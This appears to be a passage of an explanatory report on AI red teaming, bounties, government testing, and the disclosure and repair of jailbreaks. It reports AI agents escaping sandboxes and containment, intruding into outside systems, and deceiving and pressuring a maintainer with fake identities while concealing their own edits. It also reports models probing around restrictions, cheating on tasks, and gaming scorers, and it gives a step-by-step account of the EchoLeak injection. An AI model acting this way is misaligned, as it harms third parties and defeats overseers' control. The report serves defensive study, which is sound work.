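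Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their agent cuts the work "from weeks to hours", but they report no timed comparison. They say that a full assessment would take days, and that they haven't compared the agent's choices with those of experts. Their headline attack success rate of 85% seems to be the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, but 152 of those findings were of low severity. The remaining 421 match the total of 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of attacks) and 20 partial ones. The paper shows that an agent can run a large batch of known attacks quickly, but not that it tests as well as a specialist.

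Programmers already run automatic tests whenever someone changes a program's code, a practice called continuous integration. A short AI security test can run then too, and a longer search can run before a release. Zhang and colleagues designed CART for both uses. Each CART round calls three models and depends on the previous round, so a 1,000-round search makes about 3,000 calls and is too slow to repeat after every small edit. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends a new round of red teaming especially when an application's structure changes. An attack by outsiders can also prompt a run. When OpenAI sees a new technique used against its products, it can give the technique to its automated attacker to imitate and vary.

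A confirmed finding can then become a regression test, which testers rerun after later changes to check that the flaw hasn't returned. They need the exact prompt, the target's response or actions, and the reason for the verdict, all of which CART saves. They also need to run the test many times. If a repair lowers an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%, there is still a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the attack will fail in all of 20 reruns, making the flaw look fixed. A release rule should therefore set a maximum success rate for the attack and a minimum number of runs.

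A growing collection of regression tests is still a static test set, so it can't replace a fresh search. It also loses value as evidence if developers train the model on the same attacks. Zhang and colleagues advise keeping the training and test cases separate. OpenAI did this in one test of GPT-5.6, training on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing on the stronger half.

Testers also have to contain the attacker. CART's agents use imitation tools that record each call and return a fixed answer, so a successful attack deletes no real files. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. Containment failed in July 2026 during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, not of guardrails. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and spent about four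 and a half days intruding into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What the scorer leaves out

An automated attacker gets better at whatever its scorer rewards, which may not be what the tester cares about. When Padmakumar and colleagues used a garak detector as the only reward in early experiments, the attacks were less complex, and the attacker more often satisfied the detector without achieving the real goal. They found no significant examples of this after they switched to detailed rubrics and more varied instructions.

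OpenAI's attackers exploited their scorers too. In one exercise, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won without exposing a weakness that anyone would care about. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. The researchers block some other tricks with extra rules, such as one that rejects a jailbreak if it already contains the harmful text and asks only for a translation.

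False successes waste time, but people can find and discard them. Weaknesses that the scorer never rewards are harder to deal with because reviewers have nothing to check. An attacker may also miss weaknesses that its training seldom covered. GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text injections. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not try.

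Even so, these programs can find methods that people have missed. OpenAI reports that its Atlas attacker used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. In June 2026, GPT-Red found injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails or files, where another agent might read them. Cross compares this to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. OpenAI's examples show single agents copying the text in simulations, but they don't show it spreading from one agent to another. OpenAI has since begun explicitly rewarding GPT-Red for self-copying injections during training.

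People have lost some of the advantage over automated search that Nasr and colleagues found in 2025. GPT-Red's later result suggests that a trained attacker can now beat many people when the scenario and goal are already set. But in June 2026, six months after OpenAI described its Atlas loop, researchers at the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). This shows that OpenAI's testing hadn't closed the weakness, though an automated attacker may have been able to find it.

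OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which attackers manipulate people with plausible stories. An automated attacker can write such stories, but a person usually decides which situations and losses are worth testing. In the vending-machine test, GPT-Red worked out how to pose as an administrator, while OpenAI's researchers chose the machine and the three goals.

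## What do outside testers add?

A developer's own staff choose what its red team and automated attackers try. Outsiders may think of other attacks, and they have less reason to want the product to pass. Some also have knowledge that a company would find hard to hire for, such as fluency in a rare language or classified information about threats. Outside testers are seldom fully independent, though, because the developer usually decides what they can see and often pays them.

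### Open contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online platform called the Arena, where people compete for prize money by making AI models break their rules. In 2025 it held a contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which people attacked AI agents. Contestants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. In one example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an attacker talks a medical assistant into opening another patient's records over several turns.

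The organisers then tested 19 models by replaying a selection of the most effective attacks. Nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries, and larger or more capable models were not much more resistant. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so an attacker could develop an attack on a poorly protected model and then use it on a better protected one. Because these attacks were the best of a very large number, the results show what a well-informed attacker can do, and an average attacker would do worse.

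A later contest covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Contestants saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts.

The organisers removed duplicate attacks only when the text was identical, so a contestant who reworded a working attack could score several successes with one idea. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models to make the comparison fair to models without it, so customers who use the same models with reasoning switched on may see different results.

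Gray Swan has since made this contest a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists a round in late 2025 and five more between early 2026 and August. Repeated rounds come closer to continuous testing than a single contest, because each round can include new models and contestants can try new methods.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, IPI Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes. The sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest targeted the software that developers actually use to connect their models to tools, and Gray Swan planned to add scenarios every week until 2 November.

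Contestants on Gray Swan's public Arena attack only models with guardrails on, in simulated environments. Models without guardrails appear only in private contests, where Gray Swan vets the participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements. A person has to direct any AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars contestants who ignore an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk as the work has become more technical. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent may now mean planting hidden text on a website and setting up the software that reads it. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community, though Fredrikson said keeping them engaged had taken a lot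 of work. The new Arena offers beginners' exercises and training certificates, partly to attract more people.

### Bounties and invited experts

In a bounty programme, a developer pays outsiders for finding flaws that meet conditions it set in advance. Several AI developers have offered bounties for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's guardrails across a wide range of forbidden requests.

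Anthropic's first results show that what outside testers find depends heavily on who takes part and which system they attack. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype that used classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. By Anthropic's account, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version that refused far fewer of them. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

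OpenAI set similar terms for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different jailbreaks. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, which limits what anyone else can learn from the results.

In October 2025, Google launched an AI bounty programme that offered up to $30,000 for reports of attacks, such as those that make a product act against its user. The programme excluded jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, which Google preferred to receive as ordinary user feedback. Google said it had already paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products.

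If nobody claims a bounty, the developer knows only that nobody reported a qualifying flaw on those terms. Someone who found a universal jailbreak might prefer to sell or use it, and $25,000 may not keep a specialist searching for long. A claimed bounty is much stronger evidence, because it comes with an attack the developer can reproduce.

Developers can also invite people for their expertise. On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes it as an extension of the company's own red team. Specialists in particular languages, regions or kinds of attack will join Microsoft's red-teaming operations. Microsoft has also funded research on AI safety and security at 18 university labs on six continents.

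The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't require the labs to study its products or deliver particular results. They are also small. A University of Washington lab received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), as did a research group at NYU (NYU, 2026). If the other 16 received as much, the total would be $450,000. The alliance is evidence that Microsoft sees gaps in its own expertise, but the announcement reports no findings, so it's too early to say whether outsiders are filling them.

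### Government institutes

Government testers can use classified information about threats, and developers have given some of them access that contestants never get. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the main examples. More recent documents refer to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

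In late 2024 the two bodies, then both called safety institutes, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving them what AISI called in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that the companies had not made public. Anthropic also provided versions of its models with and without safeguards, and let the testers see its classifiers' scores for each input. With this information, a tester can tell which layer stopped an attack and concentrate on getting past it.

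Anthropic's account of this work has the clearest example of government findings changing safeguards during development. The company gave both bodies prototypes of its classifiers before deploying them. The testers found that text could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that example. The company published no success rates from before and after the changes, so the account doesn't show how much safer the system became.

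CAISI's best-documented finding came in July 2025, after the release of ChatGPT agent, when it found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. Other protections seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker until the testers combined them with a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Like Microsoft's two-injection test, this work took skill in both conventional hacking and attacking models.

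Public evidence of the institutes' wider effect is limited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. The UK government (2025) similarly stated that the institute was helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used, but named no case. Companies have good reasons to keep such details secret, at least until they have fixed the flaw, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often a finding delays or changes a product.

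### The dispute over access

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but this hardly seemed to matter in the spring of 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, which came out at about the same time.

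In its announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries. The announcement gave no reason why AISI was not among the first to get the model. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and others.

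On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, inferred that AISI would not get to test the new models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but neither company commented. By then the models were on sale, so AISI could no longer find problems in them before release.

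*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons that a senior US official gave Politico for this order. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and it claimed first review "because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense, since a model that is good at finding flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed theirs. But it concerns the order of testing, not the quality of AISI's work. If the US review ends only shortly before a release, AISI may have too little time to find anything that the developer can still fix.

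The White House dropped its request after 17 days. The *Telegraph* revealed the change on 11 October, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its pre-release access to models. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for this and was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

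As of early December 2026, AISI again has a promise of access but still no right to it. Giving it that right would take legislation, and in October AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on privileged access, partly by helping British testing companies meet a standard that the national accreditation service could certify. AISI can also test models with downloadable weights without permission. In 2026 it compared the hacking abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models.

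### Harm caused by testing

Testing can also harm people who aren't involved in it. In July 2026 AISI ran one of its simulated hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

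The most serious attempt targeted a public open-source project. An agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code, then created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people files intended to get them or their coding assistants to run malicious code, and it planted instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

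AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, which meant they didn't have to escape from their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents' instructions did not rule out deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the task seem impossible without going beyond the exercise, but agents misbehaved in some correctly described runs too.

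The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also said it would arrange an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

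Other outside testing had gone wrong in a similar way. Anthropic reported four incidents in hacking tests built by one of its evaluation partners. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic searched its other test transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and network controls restrict what it can reach. Live monitoring of each test can flag or block actions outside its scope. Test designers must assume that a model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved as intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on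 1 October that the institute had made the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing.

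## What happens after a weakness is found?

Someone who finds a weakness usually reports it to the developer, who tries to reproduce it, rates how serious it is, repairs it and tests the repair. Afterwards, the finder or the developer may tell the public. Each step is harder when the weakness is in a model.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot answers an employee's questions using their email, files and chats. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak, and it worked as follows:

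1. The attacker sends an email with instructions that seem to be meant for the person reading it. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model reads them together.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an image address that contains confidential text. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but it misses this one because of its unusual notation.
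4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. It should accept images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker, with the confidential text in it.

Microsoft tried a fix in April and then found related problems. It finished the repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said no customers had been affected. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told *Fortune* that five months was a very long time for such a fix. He put the delay down partly to the flaw's novelty, which meant it took time to involve the right people at Microsoft.

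Microsoft didn't explain the repair in its advisory, so outsiders can't tell whether the company corrected ordinary code, such as the link filter, or only retrained the classifier, which would be a weaker repair.

### Reproduction and severity

A developer who receives a report first has to reproduce the attack. If an attack works one time in ten, the developer needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed, so a few failures are no reason to dismiss a report. In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI published principles for programmes that collect such reports. Under these principles, reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

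Severity is harder to agree on. EchoLeak's severity score comes from a standard formula for software flaws, based on how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. The damage from a jailbreak depends on what the attacker can do with the model that they couldn't do without it.

A dispute over the severity of a weakness took one of the leading models offline in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because every other model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5,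 could write the same exploit. While the model was offline, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested and blamed the crisis on the lack of a settled process for assessing a jailbreak.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could learn of it. The total score sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

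A jailbreak's severity rating needs a date, because it depends on what other tools can find at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, because nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. CNAS proposes a similar scale that also considers whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent.

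The developer usually rates the finding. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support Anthropic's draft but point out that developers have a reason to rate findings low, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals.

### Kinds of repair

The fastest response is to withdraw the feature or the model. This works even if no one understands the flaw, but legitimate users lose the service too. Fable 5, for example, was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July.

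A developer can instead leave an agent running with fewer permissions, for example by stopping it from emailing anyone outside the company. This is often only a change of settings, so it can take effect within hours, and testers can check it as they would ordinary software. However, the agent can no longer do jobs that need the permission. Alternatively, the developer can keep the permission but require a person to approve each use. That slows the work down, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading them. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent to switch on a tool called Auto-Review, which picks out actions that look risky and refers them back to the user. Users then have fewer actions to review, but this only helps if the tool picks out the right ones.

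Changing the model's instructions is also quick and needs no training. A developer might add a warning about a newly reported trick to the system prompt. This repair is weak because the model may not follow the warning.

A new or updated classifier takes longer, since developers need examples of the attack and of harmless requests that resemble it. Anthropic trained one for Fable 5 while the model was offline. The company reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users may still get an answer. A classifier doesn't change the main model's weights and can't disturb its other behaviour, but the developer has to pay to run it on every request.

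Adversarial training, which OpenAI used for Atlas, is usually the slowest repair because the developer has to repeat its pre-release tests on the new weights. But the model keeps its resistance to the attack wherever it is deployed, whereas a classifier protects only the service it is attached to.

Developers often restrict a system quickly while they work on a slower repair. During a limited internal trial, one of OpenAI's long-running research models kept probing for ways around its restrictions. According to IT Brief UK, the company cut off access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to behave better during long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then brought the model back for restricted use.

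### Do repairs stop variants of an attack?

Blocking the reported prompt is easy, but a repair is much more useful if it also stops the attacker's next version. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether repairs can do this. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole family after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a perfect defence in advance. A language model uses one successful jailbreak to generate imitations aimed at other forbidden requests, 1,000 for each type of jailbreak. The developer then uses these, along with harmless prompts, to update the defence.

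The experiment covered six types of jailbreak and five ways of using the imitations:

- training an existing classifier further
- writing text patterns to block
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts
- showing the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks
- adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt

Further training of the classifier worked best. With one example of each type, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same type and by 93.6% on altered versions. In one altered version, the classifier was trained on requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher or in number codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. Text patterns also worked well against attacks of the same type, but much less well against altered ones. Writing more imitations helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them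 helped only modestly.

Those results are encouraging, but Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was trying to beat the repaired classifier. The method also relies on the developer noticing successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. The models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, are now long out of date.

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a system that automates the whole repair. One model checks every reply before the user sees it. When it finds a harmful one, a second model writes a new rule to block similar prompts, and the rule takes effect without human approval. The system wrote about 240 rules in response to 520 attacks, and only 0.27% of attacks got a harmful reply through to the user. That rate was low mostly because of the model that checks replies. The rules alone stopped 68.5%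 of attacks the system hadn't seen before, and the rest still needed the slower check.

A harder test lets the attacker respond to each repair. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a repeated contest between a red team and a blue team, both made of AI agents. In one experiment, the red agent wrote jailbreaks, and the blue agent studied the successful ones and added rules to a guardrail. After four rounds, the guardrail stopped 45% of the latest attacks, up from 0%, and the attacker needed an average of 11.09 turns to succeed, up from 1.50. Later versions of the guardrail also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the new rules hadn't undone the old ones.

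More than half of the newest attacks still succeeded after the last repair. The loop made attacks take about seven times as much effort, which may discourage a casual attacker but not an automated one. Huang and colleagues also tested the guardrail on four outside collections of jailbreaks, and on one of them the share it stopped rose from 96% to 99%. The outside tests had little room to show improvement from such a high starting point. They were also static, unlike the contest.

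Developers' own repairs can also block an attack without blocking its variants. Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and the company gives no figure for variants. Radware found a way around OpenAI's first patch for the flaw it had reported in OpenAI's Gmail agent.

### Side effects of repairs

The contest between AI agents also covered ten ordinary flaws in a pharmacy management program. For these, the blue agent changed the program's code, and by the fifth round it had fixed 90% of the flaws without breaking the program. When the agents cooperated instead of competing, the attack failed in as many as 60% of cases only because the service no longer worked. In some of these cases, an agent may have deleted a critical file. If a retest had only repeated the attack, these cases would have counted as successful repairs.

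For guardrails, the equivalent failure is refusing legitimate requests. In Slater's tests, Llama Guard 4, a ready-made classifier from Meta, caught 92% of attacks but also flagged 224 of 520 harmless prompts (43%). The automatically written rules flagged an average of 1.54% of them across three models. Combining the two blocked every attack but kept Llama Guard's high false-alarm rate.

Refusing even 1.54% of harmless requests is a lot for a popular service. A chatbot that gets a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, would refuse about 15,400 harmless requests a day, or 154 for every attack. Peng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by adjusting their classifier's threshold so that it refused about as many harmless prompts as before the repair. Anthropic accepted more refusals. It had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless,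 and it says the June repair flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It hasn't published how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the extra refusals.

### Disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, waits an agreed time for a repair, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures between researchers and software companies since 1988. Aim disclosed EchoLeak in the same way.

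This practice works poorly for jailbreaks. A fix may not stop variants, so publishing the details can help attackers even after the original jailbreak is fixed. The jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, because developers use similar training methods, overlapping data and similar safeguards. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If only one company hears about such a jailbreak, the others stay exposed.

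Models with downloadable weights are even harder to repair than hosted models, where a fix takes effect as soon as the developer installs it. The developer can publish a safer version and a warning, but it can't recall copies that people already have, so each owner decides whether to update. Owners can also run the model without its filters or train away its refusals.

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies admit only approved researchers, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and it isn't clear whether researchers may warn other developers. Anthropic opened a less restrictive programme for hacking-related jailbreaks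 of Fable 5 after the June suspension. Reports to this programme are unpaid, but anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and got only an automatic reply. His email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon.

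Several groups have proposed better ways to handle reports of AI flaws. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues recommend a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. They want developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who look for them in good faith. They also propose shared infrastructure for passing each report to everyone the flaw affects.

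The NCSC and AISI gave more cautious advice in September 2025. Their principles cover two kinds of programme, which Professional Security calls Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. They advise developers to define clearly what counts as a success, and to review the system and deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports. They warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme alone doesn't make a model safer. They leave open how to rate a bypass without knowing where people will use the model, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

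Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, vet the people who submit them, and rate every jailbreak on the same published scale. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, give the developers a limited time to fix the problem, and help the finder publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on how long each company took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has direct experience of the problem and a professional interest in the solution. CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on other companies' models.

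A clearinghouse would need strong security because it would hold working attacks on many models. It would also depend on developers agreeing to take part. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a related tool for sending reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

### What the CVE system covers

EchoLeak's number comes from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main public catalogue of security flaws. An entry gives a flaw one shared name, and companies use the catalogue to decide what to patch. EchoLeak's entry shows that CVE can cover a flaw in a hosted AI product, even when customers have nothing to install.

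CVE covers flaws in AI models much less well than flaws in the software around them, because a jailbreak doesn't fit an entry that lists affected versions. A jailbreak may affect models from several companies and may never be completely fixed in any version. An opinion piece from the trade association techUK (2025) says that the CVE process won't work for AI threats at all. EchoLeak is a counterexample, since much of that attack ran through ordinary software. A company that relies on CVE alone will hear about many flaws in its AI products but probably few of the jailbreaks that affect the models inside them.

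### Containment and recovery

Most repairs take days or longer, so developers also need a way to stop a system that is already doing damage. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

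OpenAI said on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it could now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. The system that does this, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, connects to every research job that runs a model, and it also stops their output if Control Room itself breaks down. It halts output in the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build an off switch into each program. The delay occurs because the servers store each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

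The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene. In September, a working Control Room could have ended the incident in under 20 minutes if the person who acknowledged the alert had acted at once. Most of that time would have been spent noticing the problem, and a faster switch can't shorten that step. Control Room also covers OpenAI's research systems, not the products its customers use, and it can't take back an email that an agent has already sent.

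After stopping an agent, people have to find out what it did and undo what they can. They read the logs, restore altered files, and remove any hidden instructions that could restart the attack. They also cancel passwords and access keys that may have leaked. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub access key in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Retraining the model cannot make that key secret again, so the only remedy is to cancel it.

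After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It used two independent layers to block the route the model had taken, abandoned that model's training run and planned to start a new one.

Recovery also involves telling the people affected, since they may need to check their own systems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, an internal safety group decides. In June one of the company's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities didn't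 hear about the bypass until September.

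## Are defences gaining on attackers?

Defences gain on attackers when the cost of breaking a system rises faster than what attackers can spend. A falling attack success rate doesn't show this by itself, because replayed attacks can fail while new ones succeed. The cost of a break is roughly the hours of skilled work it takes, multiplied by the price of an hour. Developers have increased the hours needed, at least for some systems, but AI models that can do the attacker's work are lowering the price.

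How much an attacker will pay also depends on what they expect to gain. A cost of $1,000 would put off someone who wants a chatbot to say something offensive for a joke, but not a gang that expects to steal $100,000.

### What attackers can afford

AISI estimates the length of hacking task that an AI model can complete on its own 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate gives nearly a threefold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

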